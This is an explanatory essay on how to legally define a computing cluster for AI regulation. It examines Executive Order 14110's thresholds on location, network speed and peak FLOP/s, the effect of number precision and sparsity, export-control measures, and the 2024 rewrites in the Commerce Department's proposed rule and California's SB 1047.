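# Defining a computing cluster for regulation: the Executive Order 14110 threshold and its alternatives

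## What a computing cluster is and what a legal definition must do

A computing cluster is a group of machines with AI chips, networked so that they can all work on one task. Companies use clusters to train AI models, a process that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model performs well, and then to run the finished models for customers. The largest clusters have become industrial sites. Colossus, owned by the company xAI, was the leading system in March 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it contained 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households use.

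Governments that want some control over advanced AI often start with this hardware. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, and large numbers of them need buildings and electricity. For these reasons, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, meaning that an authority can find it, deny it to someone and count it.

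A law on clusters has to say which ones it covers. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, used a test of location, network speed and peak computing capacity. Other rules and proposals use the number of chips, the power supply or what a site could produce.

### From the chip to the campus

The basic part of a computing cluster is the chip. Most AI chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which perform thousands of multiplications at once. The current Rubin GPU from NVIDIA, the leading designer of such chips, has 288 gigabytes of its own fast memory. Two Rubin GPUs and one general-purpose processor form a module that NVIDIA calls a "superchip". Two superchips fit into a tray, which works as a server, according to NVIDIA's technical description. Eighteen trays fill one liquid-cooled rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which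 holds 72 GPUs.

Chips that train one model must constantly exchange results, because each chip holds only part of the model or works on only part of the data. A slow link leaves expensive chips idle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats high-bandwidth communication between chips as a key requirement for training the most advanced systems. Each GPU in the Vera Rubin rack can exchange 3 terabytes per second with the others in the rack over NVIDIA's own links, but only 0.45 terabytes per second, about a seventh as much, with other racks.

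Laws usually state network speed in gigabits per second (Gbit/s). There are eight bits in a byte, so 0.45 terabytes per second is 3,600 Gbit/s. NVIDIA's figure adds the traffic in both directions, so the speed in one direction is 1,800 Gbit/s. Both numbers are far above the 100 Gbit/s in the order. Under a higher threshold, the choice between them could decide whether a cluster is covered, so the text would have to say whether to count one direction or both, and at which link.

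Racks are arranged in rows in a building, and a campus may have several buildings connected by optical fibre. NVIDIA's specification for a large site has 40,000 Rubin GPUs in about 555 racks, with 100 megawatts of power.

### FLOP, FLOP/s and peak capacity

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP measures the total amount of computation in a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of hardware.

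A cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the order's threshold for clusters, would take 11.6 days to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the order's threshold for models (10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds). A cluster one tenth as fast would take 116 days.

Both results assume that every chip works at its rated maximum throughout the run. No real run achieves this, because chips wait for data, memory and each other. If the faster cluster sustained a third of its rated speed, the run would last about 35 days. Regulators still tend to use the maximum because it depends only on the hardware, not on the skill of the people who run it. A cluster's peak capacity is the sum of its chips' rated maximum speeds. Pilz and colleagues use this method to calculate a peak capacity of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for Colossus, which has 200,000 chips at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

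A chip's rated speed, however, depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. FP16 is a 16-bit floating-point format, FP8 is an 8-bit one, and INT8 stores whole numbers in 8 bits. Shorter numbers are less exact, but a chip can process more of them per second. Training has moved from 32 bits to 16 and partly to 8, so a chip's 8-bit speed matters in practice.

A chip may also support sparsity, a feature that skips multiplications by zero. This makes the chip faster on data with many zeros, so its maker can quote a higher speed than the chip reaches on ordinary, "dense" data. NVIDIA's figures for the Rubin generation show how much the two choices matter. All speeds are in petaFLOP/s, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

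| Unit | Rubin GPUs | FP16, dense | FP8, dense | 4-bit, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 4 | 17.5 | 50 |
| Tray | 4 | 16 | 70 | 200 |
| Rack | 72 | 288 | 1,260 | 3,600 |
| 100-megawatt site | 40,000 | 160,000 | 700,000 | 2,000,000 |

The site in the last row has a peak capacity of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at FP16 and 2 × 10²¹ in the sparse 4-bit format. In TF32, NVIDIA's fast substitute for 32-bit numbers, its capacity is 8 × 10¹⁹, which is below the order's threshold. The same chips' capacity therefore varies by a factor of 25 depending on the number format. A law that sets a limit in operations per second without specifying a precision leaves room to argue for any of these figures.

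### Total processing performance and the H100-equivalent

US export controls deal with this problem through a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department agency (BIS for short) that decides which chips need an export licence:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

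MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Data sheets count this as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication.

The standard example is NVIDIA's H100. Colossus contains about 150,000 of these chips. The H100's rated speed at FP16 is 989 trillion FLOP/s without sparsity, so its MacTOPS value is 494.5 and its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Multiplying by bit length offsets the speed a chip gains from using shorter numbers. In the rule's illustration, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. Sparse speeds do not count. If a chip's TPP differs by precision, the highest value applies.

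The offset works less well for newer chips. By the formula, a Rubin GPU has a TPP of 4,000 × 16 = 64,000 at FP16 but 17,500 × 8 = 140,000 at FP8, and the higher value counts. This affects another common unit, the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mixed stock of chips as a number of H100s. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion FLOP/s at FP16. A Rubin GPU equals about four H100s by FP16 performance but almost nine by TPP. A limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore allow roughly 25,000 Rubin GPUs if measured by FP16 performance and 11,000 if measured by TPP.

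The Bureau of Industry and Security still uses TPP in its export rules. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) makes a TPP below 21,000 one condition for chip exports to China to receive case-by-case review instead of the agency's previous presumption of denial.

### Electric power

IT power is the electricity that the computers draw. Facility power adds cooling, losses in transformers and everything else on the site. If the extra load comes to 20 per cent of the IT load, a site with 100 megawatts of facility power has about 83 megawatts for its computers. A 100-megawatt threshold therefore covers more sites if it refers to facility power than to IT power.

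Facility power has the practical advantage of already being metered. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates power monitoring as deployable today for coarse detection. Power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of its false-alarm rate.

### Thresholds for sites and for training runs

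The order had both a site threshold, based on the hardware at a place, and a training-run threshold, based on the computation a developer uses to train one model. It required reporting on any model trained with "greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations" (quoted in *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024), with a lower figure for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The European Union's AI Act has a training-run threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A cluster at the order's site threshold, running at full speed, could perform that much computation in 28 hours.

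A site threshold gives an authority earlier notice than a threshold on the size of a training run. Hardware exists before anyone trains a model on it, and its owner knows from the purchase orders what will arrive. The developer, who may rent the machines, is the first to know the size of a run. But a site threshold also covers sites that only run finished models for customers.

The order's threshold can also miss training. A cluster one tenth as fast as the threshold, equal to about 10,000 H100s, could in principle train a 10²⁶ FLOP model in four months without any duty to report the site. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) concedes that the high threshold leaves out some clusters capable of training frontier AI, meaning models at the leading edge of capability, but defends it as a way to identify the companies that matter. That defence is reasonable for a first register but would be weak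 for a ban.

### Reporting, licensing and ownership

How much error is acceptable in a definition depends on the legal consequences of meeting it. Under a reporting duty, an owner included by mistake has to fill in forms and disclose some commercial information. This harm is small, so the legislator can set a low threshold. Wrongly leaving out a site does more harm, because an incomplete register misleads the people who rely on it.

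A licence imposes a heavier burden. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2026 rule on case-by-case review of chip exports requires the exporter to certify that American customers will not have to wait, to keep shipments to China and Macau within half the American volume, and to submit the goods to an independent laboratory. These duties concern exports, but they suggest how burdensome a licence for computing sites might be. An operator wrongly required to get a licence may lose months of construction, while one wrongly exempted runs a large site free of the conditions that bind its competitors.

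Errors in the definition are more serious when it determines what the state will own. An owner whose cluster is wrongly included loses it, and courts will examine the boundary closely, while a wrongly excluded cluster leaves in private hands something the state had decided only it should hold. A rough definition that is adequate for a register would be hard to defend as grounds for taking a building from its owner.

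### Five tests for a definition

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) derives requirements for legal definitions from European and American law. The paper is about definitions of AI, but most of its requirements also apply to hardware, and four of the five tests below come from it. The fifth comes from the physical nature of a cluster.

The definition should cover the intended sites. In Schuett's terms, it should be neither over-inclusive, which violates proportionality, nor under-inclusive, which makes the law ineffective. For AI hardware, the usual advice is to set a high threshold. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI. O'Gara and colleagues would focus on the few developers that train with more than about 100,000 H100s and exempt start-ups and academic researchers.

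Sastry and colleagues write that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. Ansari objects that the American, European and British arrangements all rely on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical check. Both are right, because anyone with a list of a cluster's chips can quickly calculate its peak capacity, but the list is hard for an outsider to obtain. Cloud companies keep records of chips and usage for billing, but those records do not cover companies that build clusters for their own use. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the public information they gathered on AI supercomputers worldwide covered only 10 to 20 per cent of total capacity.

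The owner needs to know in advance whether the law applies. Schuett asks for a definition that is precise and understandable, and that people can apply with the information they normally have. A performance threshold that doesn't state its numerical precision format does not meet this standard, even if the number itself is exact.

The fourth test is how well the definition ages. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading clusters doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, and they project 2 × 10²² FLOP/s for 2030, 200 times the order's figure. A threshold that only the leader crosses today will soon cover ordinary sites. For their own data, Pilz and colleagues used a moving threshold, set at 1 per cent of the speed of the leading system at the time. A law could do the same, but it would be less clear, since an owner's duties would depend on somebody else's machine. The formula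 for measuring speed can also become outdated. In 2006 the US government replaced the one it used for export control. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the old formula had not kept up with computer design and failed to separate cheap off-the-shelf machines from the specialised ones that mattered for national security.

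Finally, a legal definition must specify where a site ends. Researchers disagree about this even when they use the same chips and the same arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues require a single "contiguous campus", while Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any computing power that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. Suppose a company has two buildings on one campus, each with a peak capacity of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If a threshold of 10²⁰ applies to each building, the company has nothing to report. If it applies to the campus, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁰ and the company must report. If the buildings are 50 kilometres apart with a fast link between them, the answer depends on whether the law defines a site by its physical location or by its network connections.

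## Executive Order 14110: the definition of October 2023

Executive Order 14110 defined the boundaries of a cluster by both physical location and network connections. A company with two buildings 50 kilometres apart had two clusters, however fast the link between them. Machines in the same hall also belonged to different clusters if only slow links joined them.

The definition is in section 4.2(b)(ii). The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) has the official text, in which a cluster must meet four conditions:

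- Its machines are "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- They are "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s".
- They have a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second.
- That capacity is "for training AI".

The rest of the order does little to clarify these words. The 33 entries in Section 3 define terms from "agency" to "watermarking", but not "computing cluster", "datacenter" or "machine".

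### One datacenter

In ordinary use, "data centre" can mean one building or a campus of several buildings with a shared power supply. The order's wording fits both meanings, so it is unclear whether a company must report two buildings on one campus that are each below the threshold but together above it.

The word "single" in the order's phrase "single datacenter" suggests that each building counts separately, but the purpose of the rule suggests treating a campus as one datacenter. Sastry and colleagues describe the order's reporting duty as covering clusters that companies could use for training runs of 10²⁶ operations, and two neighbouring buildings connected by optical fibre could host such a run. A cautious owner would have reported the campus, because an unnecessary report would have done little harm.

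Neither reading covers a training run that uses machines in distant cities. The condition also does not depend on who owns the machines. Several companies rent space in many data centres, so only the network condition separates one company's cluster from another's.

### Transitive connection

Each server in a large cluster has a cable to a switch, a device that passes traffic on, and the switches have cables to other switches, so no machine has a direct link to all the others. Two machines are transitively connected if a chain of these links joins them and every link is fast enough.

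To apply the test, draw a point for each machine and a line between two points wherever the link runs at more than 100 Gbit/s. All the machines that can be reached from a starting point by following the lines belong to the same cluster. Take five machines with these links:

| Link | Speed (Gbit/s) | Over 100? |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 400 | Yes |
| B to C | 200 | Yes |
| C to D | 100 | No |
| D to E | 400 | Yes |

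Machines A and C have no direct link, but they are connected through B, so A, B and C form one cluster. The link from C to D runs at exactly 100 Gbit/s, which is not "over" 100, so D and E form a separate cluster.

Suppose each letter stands for a hall of machines with a peak capacity of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The first cluster has 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and the second 6 × 10¹⁹, so the owner has nothing to report. If the owner replaces the slow link with a 200 Gbit/s one, the five halls become a single cluster of 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which must be reported even though the number of chips is the same.

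An owner could also avoid the duty by keeping that link slow, but the two groups of halls could then hardly work on one model together. The condition is sensible to that extent, because an owner who avoided the duty this way would give up a link that training needs.

The definition works less well at separating poorly connected machines, because it does not consider the number of links between them. One 200 Gbit/s cable between two halls of 50,000 chips each makes them one cluster. If the chips in each hall share the cable equally, each gets 0.004 Gbit/s, one 25,000th of the order's 100 Gbit/s threshold. The two halls could not train a large model together in the usual way, but their owner would have to add up their capacities.

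The wording also does not specify what must run at more than 100 Gbit/s. A server with eight 50 Gbit/s network ports fails the test if the limit applies to each port and passes if it applies to the machine, which has 400 Gbit/s in total. *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, an article published in the newsletter Understanding AI the day after the signing, paraphrases the condition as more than 100 Gbit/s of "internal bandwidth". This could mean the total for the whole cluster, in which case the condition excludes almost nothing, since thousands of machines easily carry that much traffic between them.

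The word "transitively" makes most sense if the limit applies to each link, because the slowest link determines the speed of a chain. Even then, ordinary 100-gigabit equipment might or might not exceed the limit, depending on whether traffic in both directions counts. A port that sends and receives at 100 Gbit/s at the same time carries 200 Gbit/s in total. These doubts mattered little for the newest clusters of 2023, because NVIDIA's H100 servers had 400 Gbit/s ports, but they mattered for older equipment and for anyone who wanted to build a cluster outside the definition.

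### How many chips reach 10²⁰

The capacity condition excludes far more sites than the other three. It also has the largest gap, since the order does not specify a numerical precision for the operations. The table shows how many H100s it takes to reach 10²⁰ operations per second at three of the chip's rated speeds. The last two columns show how long that many chips, running at FP16, would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, the order's threshold for models.

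| H100 speed used for the count | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Chips needed | Days for 10²⁶ at full speed | Days at a third of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, dense | 989 | 101,000 | 11.6 | 35 |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 50,500 | 23 | 69 |
| FP8, sparse | 3,958 | 25,300 | 46 | 139 |

The number of chips differs by a factor of four, and the order's wording supports both ends of the range. A "theoretical maximum" most naturally means the highest speed the maker quotes, which is the sparse FP8 rating. But "for training AI" suggests a speed that developers can use in training, where most data is dense. That reading rules out the last row but doesn't decide between the first two, because developers train at 16 bits and partly at 8.

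*The AI Executive Order*, a 2023 client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as about 50,000 H100s at FP16. This assumes 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) per chip, which is NVIDIA's FP16 figure with sparsity. Without sparsity, reaching the threshold at FP16 would take twice as many H100s.

A commentary on JD Supra, a website for legal articles, started instead from NVIDIA's rating of 32 petaFLOP/s for its DGX H100 server, which holds eight H100s. The commentator rounded this down to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and concluded that the threshold required about 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips. Dividing by the unrounded rating, which is for sparse FP8, gives 3,125 servers, or 25,000 chips. The two readers' figures differed from each other and from the count at dense FP16, and neither reader mentioned sparsity.

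Section 3 creates another uncertainty by defining a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Under this definition, an owner could argue that a combined multiply-and-add step is one operation, although data sheets count it as two. That would halve the H100's calculated speed and raise the number of chips needed to reach the threshold at FP16 to 202,000. The word "assignment" would have the opposite effect, since it would include storing a value, which data sheets don't count. The Bureau of Industry and Security's September 2024 proposal counts the combined step as two operations.

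The order also has a small drafting slip. The model threshold applies to computation "greater than" 10²⁶ operations and the network condition to speeds "over" 100 Gbit/s, but the capacity condition is worded as "of" 10²⁰ operations per second, which obviously means "at least" that much.

### "For training AI"

The last three words of the definition, "for training AI", could describe either the cluster's capacity or its use. If they describe capacity, they only limit which operations count, and a site whose hardware could train a model meets the definition even if its owner uses it to run finished models for customers. If they describe use, the same site doesn't meet the definition until someone starts to train a model on it.

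The grammar supports the first reading, because the words follow "capacity". The purpose of an early register supports it too. Owners can switch the same chips from serving customers to training within days, and a definition that depended on use would require the government to know what each customer is doing. The drawback of the first reading is that the government cannot tell from a report which sites will ever be used for training.

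### What owners had to report

Section 4.2(a)(ii) required the Secretary of Commerce to impose a reporting duty within 90 days. The duty applied to companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster". They had to report the existence and location of each cluster and its total computing power.

Developers of "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, had to report much more than cluster owners, who needed only a few lines. Developers had to describe their training plans, their physical and digital security, who held the model's weights (the numbers set during training), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, predicted that anyone who trained a model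 above the American threshold would "spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies".

The order does not explain when a cluster is "potential". The word could refer to a site under construction, or to machines that would become one cluster if their owner connected them. More than one party may also "possess" the same machines, such as the company that bought the chips and a customer who has rented all of them for two years. The order gives no unit for "total computing power", so one owner could report the FP16 speed of 100,000 H100s and another the sparse FP8 speed of 25,000, and both would be registered as 10²⁰.

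The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Morrison Foerster noted that an executive order can bind private companies only if the Constitution or Congress has given the president that power, and asked whether these disclosures fell within the Act's definition of national defence, which includes military production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. In *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), Charles Blanchard, a partner at the law firm Arnold & Porter and former general counsel of the US Air Force, called the use of the Act "very aggressive". He did not expect a lawsuit, because almost all the affected companies were already working with the government voluntarily.

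The Bureau later argued in the Federal Register (2024) that the military and its suppliers would come to depend on advanced models, so the government needed to know how many companies were building them or had the hardware to do so. The Act expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of what American industry can supply for national defence. On this argument, a large cluster is industrial capacity, like a shipyard, and a register of clusters is easier to defend under the Act than a power to forbid them.

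### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Section 4.2(c) used the same cluster test for a second purpose. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models that could help in cyberattacks. Each report would disclose the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to give the same information to their American supplier. These rules relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which applies to foreign threats.

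For this purpose, a model had to need more than 10²⁶ operations, and the customer had to train it on a cluster that met the four conditions. The lower threshold for biological models did not apply here.

Because both requirements had to hold, the rule was easy to avoid. A foreign customer could rent a cluster with a peak capacity of 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s instead of 10²⁰, and 10²⁶ operations would take 12.9 days at full speed instead of 11.6. At a third of full speed, the difference would be about four days. The customer could also divide the run between two data centres. In either case, the cloud company would not have to report the run, even though it was just as large.

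Shortly before the order, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a simpler test. It adapted the checks that banks make on their customers and based its threshold on the total number of operations, which a cloud company can calculate from the chip-hours it bills. It recommended that the government review the threshold regularly, and warned that customers might split a large project into smaller ones to stay below it, as bank customers had split deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit. It also suggested that the type of cluster and the connections between its chips could help a cloud company recognise training without looking at the customer's data.

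The order made something close to this clue a requirement. One advantage is that a customer who rents a few chips for years does not trigger a report merely because their total operations have grown. But a threshold on total operations alone would have been harder to avoid.

### Where the numbers came from

The order contains no explanation for its thresholds of 100 Gbit/s and 10²⁰ operations per second. Officials did explain the threshold for models to the press in October 2023. According to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank on military affairs, an official said at a briefing that the government had set it to miss current models and probably catch the next generation. A senior official quoted in CIO Dive, a trade publication, also understood that it would "not catch any system currently on the market". The same article gives the model threshold as 10²⁶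 operations per second, which would be the combined speed of a million clusters at the 10²⁰ threshold.

The 10²⁰ figure most likely comes from the model threshold, because a cluster of that speed performs 10²⁶ operations in exactly a million seconds. Even at a third of full speed, a company with such a cluster could train a next-generation model in about five weeks, which is a plausible reason to want to know its location. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it agrees with the purpose that Sastry and colleagues give for the cluster rule.

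If the purpose was to find every site that could train such a model, the threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is too high. A cluster with a peak of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 30,000 H100s, falls below it but could finish in 116 days at a third of full speed. A cluster with a tenth of the threshold speed is less of a concern, because it would need nearly a year when also running at a third of its peak.

Under the sparse FP8 rating, the threshold falls to 25,300 H100s and most of the gap disappears. This rating is the hardest to defend as a measure of training speed, but it gives the threshold that best serves the purpose of the rule.

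The cluster test was no use for biological models, because the order set their threshold at 10²³ operations. A cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s can perform that many in 17 minutes, and about 100 H100s can in 12 days. *Training Compute Thresholds* reports that one existing model had probably crossed the biological threshold by July 2024, while no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶.

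### Clusters near the line

In 2023 very few companies could have owned a cluster this large. The commentator on JD Supra cited reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on a cluster of about 800 petaFLOP/s, less than a hundredth of the threshold. He expected that only a handful of organisations outside government could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

But NVIDIA sold half a million H100s in the third quarter of 2023, according to a press report that Pilz and colleagues cite. That would have been enough to build about five clusters at the threshold if the chips' speed is counted in dense FP16, or almost 20 if it is counted in sparse FP8.

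Colossus, the xAI system, became the first well-known borderline case. It opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, according to press reports cited in the same paper. Its peak capacity was 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at FP16, about 1 per cent below the threshold, but almost twice the threshold at FP8. The order did not specify a number format, so it was unclear whether its definition covered one of the largest AI clusters in the world. xAI later doubled the number of chips, which put Colossus above the threshold in either format.

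The government did not publish a list of clusters it thought qualified. In September 2024 the Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and described all of them as well-resourced technology companies. The lower bound of zero, almost a year after the order, suggests either that no company had yet reached the threshold or that the Bureau preferred not to be precise.

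### Early objections and replies

Most critics in 2023 wrote about the model threshold, but their arguments apply to clusters as well. Scharre called computing power a "crude proxy" for a model's capabilities, which are what policymakers care about. A cluster threshold is cruder still, because it measures the hardware for a training run that may never take place. Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that capabilities are hard to know in advance. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, argue that more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities that nobody has seen in existing ones. If so, a government that waits for evidence of danger will learn of it late, but it can count chips before training begins.

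Another objection was that companies would build just below the line. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Henshall that developers might aim for the same performance with less computation. Morrison Foerster expected both models and clusters just below the thresholds, and compared them with the chips that NVIDIA had designed to stay below the export-control limits. Staying below the line is easy for clusters, since a site with 99,000 H100s is hardly less useful than one with 101,000. The main restraint was that avoiding a short report is rarely worth redesigning a building, although some companies may have wanted to keep a new site's location secret.

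The researcher Andrew Ng feared that rules based on size would stifle innovation and favour established companies. Another prominent researcher, Yann LeCun, joined a group of executives and investors in writing to President Biden that the order would leave AI in the hands of a few rich firms. The commentary on JD Supra describes both objections but argues that it is reasonable to start with the largest models, because criminals could misuse a powerful model that anyone can download.

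The argument was a weak objection to the cluster rule in 2023, because no start-up would have bought a cluster that large by accident. At the commentary's price of $400,000 for a server with eight H100s, a cluster at the threshold cost about $5 billion if its speed was counted in dense FP16 and $1.3 billion if it was counted in sparse FP8.

The objection grows stronger as chips improve. Reaching 10²⁰ FLOP/s takes 25,000 of the current Rubin GPUs at FP16, but only about 5,700 at dense FP8. Based on NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt site, those 5,700 chips would fill about 80 racks and need about 14 megawatts. Many companies that are not frontier developers could own that much equipment.

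The order addressed this, at least on paper, by making its numbers interim. Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for models and clusters, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. The order's own numbers applied only until the Secretary had defined those conditions. Understanding AI called the model threshold arbitrary but the arrangement sensible, because better training methods might soon produce the same capabilities with less computation. *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a round-up of commentary, calls the threshold the correct move. A bigger risk was that the department would be slow to replace the numbers.

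### The survey of January 2024 and the revocation

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. This group was narrower than the one the order described, which also included companies that owned a very large cluster but only rented it out. Because the first round of reporting depended on the Bureau's list of companies, an owner's reading of "datacenter" or "theoretical maximum" mattered less than it would have under a general duty to report.

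The Defense Production Act makes the survey answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many clusters companies reported or which precision they used.

In September 2024 the Bureau proposed replacing the one-off survey with quarterly reports and changing the cluster definition, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The department never replaced the interim numbers, which lasted almost 15 months.

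After the revocation, the Bureau was no longer instructed to ask about clusters, but it probably kept the power to do so. Its authority to conduct surveys came through an older order, Executive Order 13603, from the Defense Production Act, which the revocation did not affect. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that Trump's June 2026 order instead directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to models before release.

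## The 2024 rewrites: the Commerce Department's proposed rule and California's SB 1047

The order's definition was a stopgap, and drafters rewrote it twice in 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large AI models, at the end of August. On 11 September the Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposed rule on regular reporting. Neither text became law. Both dropped the condition that a cluster's machines be in a single datacenter, and neither specified a numerical precision.

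| Condition | Order 14110 | Bureau's proposal | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | One datacenter | None | None |
| Network speed (Gbit/s) | Over 100 | Over 300 | Over 100 |
| Peak capacity (operations per second) | 10²⁰ | More than 10²⁰ | At least 10²⁰ |
| Sparse speeds | Not addressed | Do not count | Not addressed |
| Multiply-and-add step | Not addressed | Two operations | Not addressed |
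| Precision | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fewest H100s that could qualify | 25,300 | 50,500 | 25,300 |

### What the Bureau changed

Because the proposal drops the location condition, the distance between machines no longer matters. The company in the earlier example, with two sites of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s 50 kilometres apart, would have to report them as one cluster of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s if a 400 Gbit/s link joined them. The change also removes the need to decide whether a "single datacenter" is a building or a campus.

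The rewritten definition creates a new problem because large cloud companies run fast links between their own sites. Taken literally, a company with twelve linked sites across a continent, each with 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, would own one reportable cluster, even if it never trained a model on more than one of them. The cluster could also extend into another company's network wherever the two exchange traffic over a fast port.

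The proposed regulation refers to "data center networking", which a lawyer could limit to equipment inside a datacenter. On that reading, the location condition would in effect return, and the two sites 50 kilometres apart would be separate again. The explanatory part of the Federal Register notice, however, uses only the word "networking". The notice gives no reason for dropping the condition, so its purpose does not settle which reading is right.

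Raising the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s excluded almost no large clusters. NVIDIA's H100 servers have 400 Gbit/s ports, which exceed both thresholds. Servers with its previous chip, the A100, had 200 Gbit/s ports and would be excluded, but reaching 10²⁰ FLOP/s at FP16 takes about 320,000 A100s, more chips than Colossus had when it was the leading system. The change matters more for links between sites, since two campuses joined by a 200 Gbit/s line would no longer count as one cluster.

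Under the old threshold, whether a 100-gigabit port qualified depended on whether traffic was counted in both directions. The new threshold creates the same doubt about 200-gigabit ports, which fall below it if traffic is counted in one direction and exceed it, at 400, if traffic is counted in both. The Bureau still did not specify whether the threshold applies to a port or to a whole machine.

The words "without sparsity" had the largest effect on the number of chips needed to reach the threshold. They exclude the H100's sparse FP8 speed, the only speed at which 25,300 H100s reach it. A careful lawyer might have advised a company with 40,000 H100s in one hall to report under the order, but under the proposal the company would have had nothing to report.

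Under a note to the proposed regulation, a multiply-and-add step counts as two operations, so an owner could no longer halve a chip's stated speed by counting it as one.

The proposal's wording leaves the choice of numerical precision as unclear as the order's did. Colossus, as it opened in 2024, would still have been covered at FP8 but not at FP16. H100s are twice as fast at FP8 as at FP16, but NVIDIA's current Rubin chips are more than four times as fast, so the uncertainty that the Bureau reduced in 2024 would have grown again as operators bought newer chips.

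The Bureau's export rules already contained a remedy, a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the operation. The proposal treated sparse speeds and the multiply-and-add step as that measure does, but it did not multiply by bit length. A threshold of 1.6 × 10⁹ in total processing performance equals 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits. It would cover any cluster with at least about 101,000 H100s or 11,400 Rubin GPUs. Owners would not have to choose a number format, because the measure uses the highest value across formats.

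Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), a law firm's summary, calls the new cluster threshold higher than the order's. The new threshold does require faster networking and more chips, but it omits the order's location condition, so a company with many linked sites might have had to report for the first time.

The proposal's reporting duty covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and any individual in the United States. It would therefore apply to an American company's cluster in Norway, but might not apply to a site in Texas that a foreign company owned directly rather than through an American subsidiary.

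### Notices, plans and questions

Owners and developers would have emailed the Bureau by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year, listing the "applicable activities" they planned for the following six months. For clusters, these activities were acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above the threshold. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. It would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify one. According to Mayer Brown, the penalty would have been a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

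Six months' notice suits construction, because a site of this size takes longer than that to plan and build, but it suits purchases less well. A company that decided on 20 April to buy an existing cluster and closed the deal in June would not have had to report it until 15 July. After a notice, a company with nothing further to report would have had to send a short confirmation each quarter. After seven in a row, it could have stopped until something changed.

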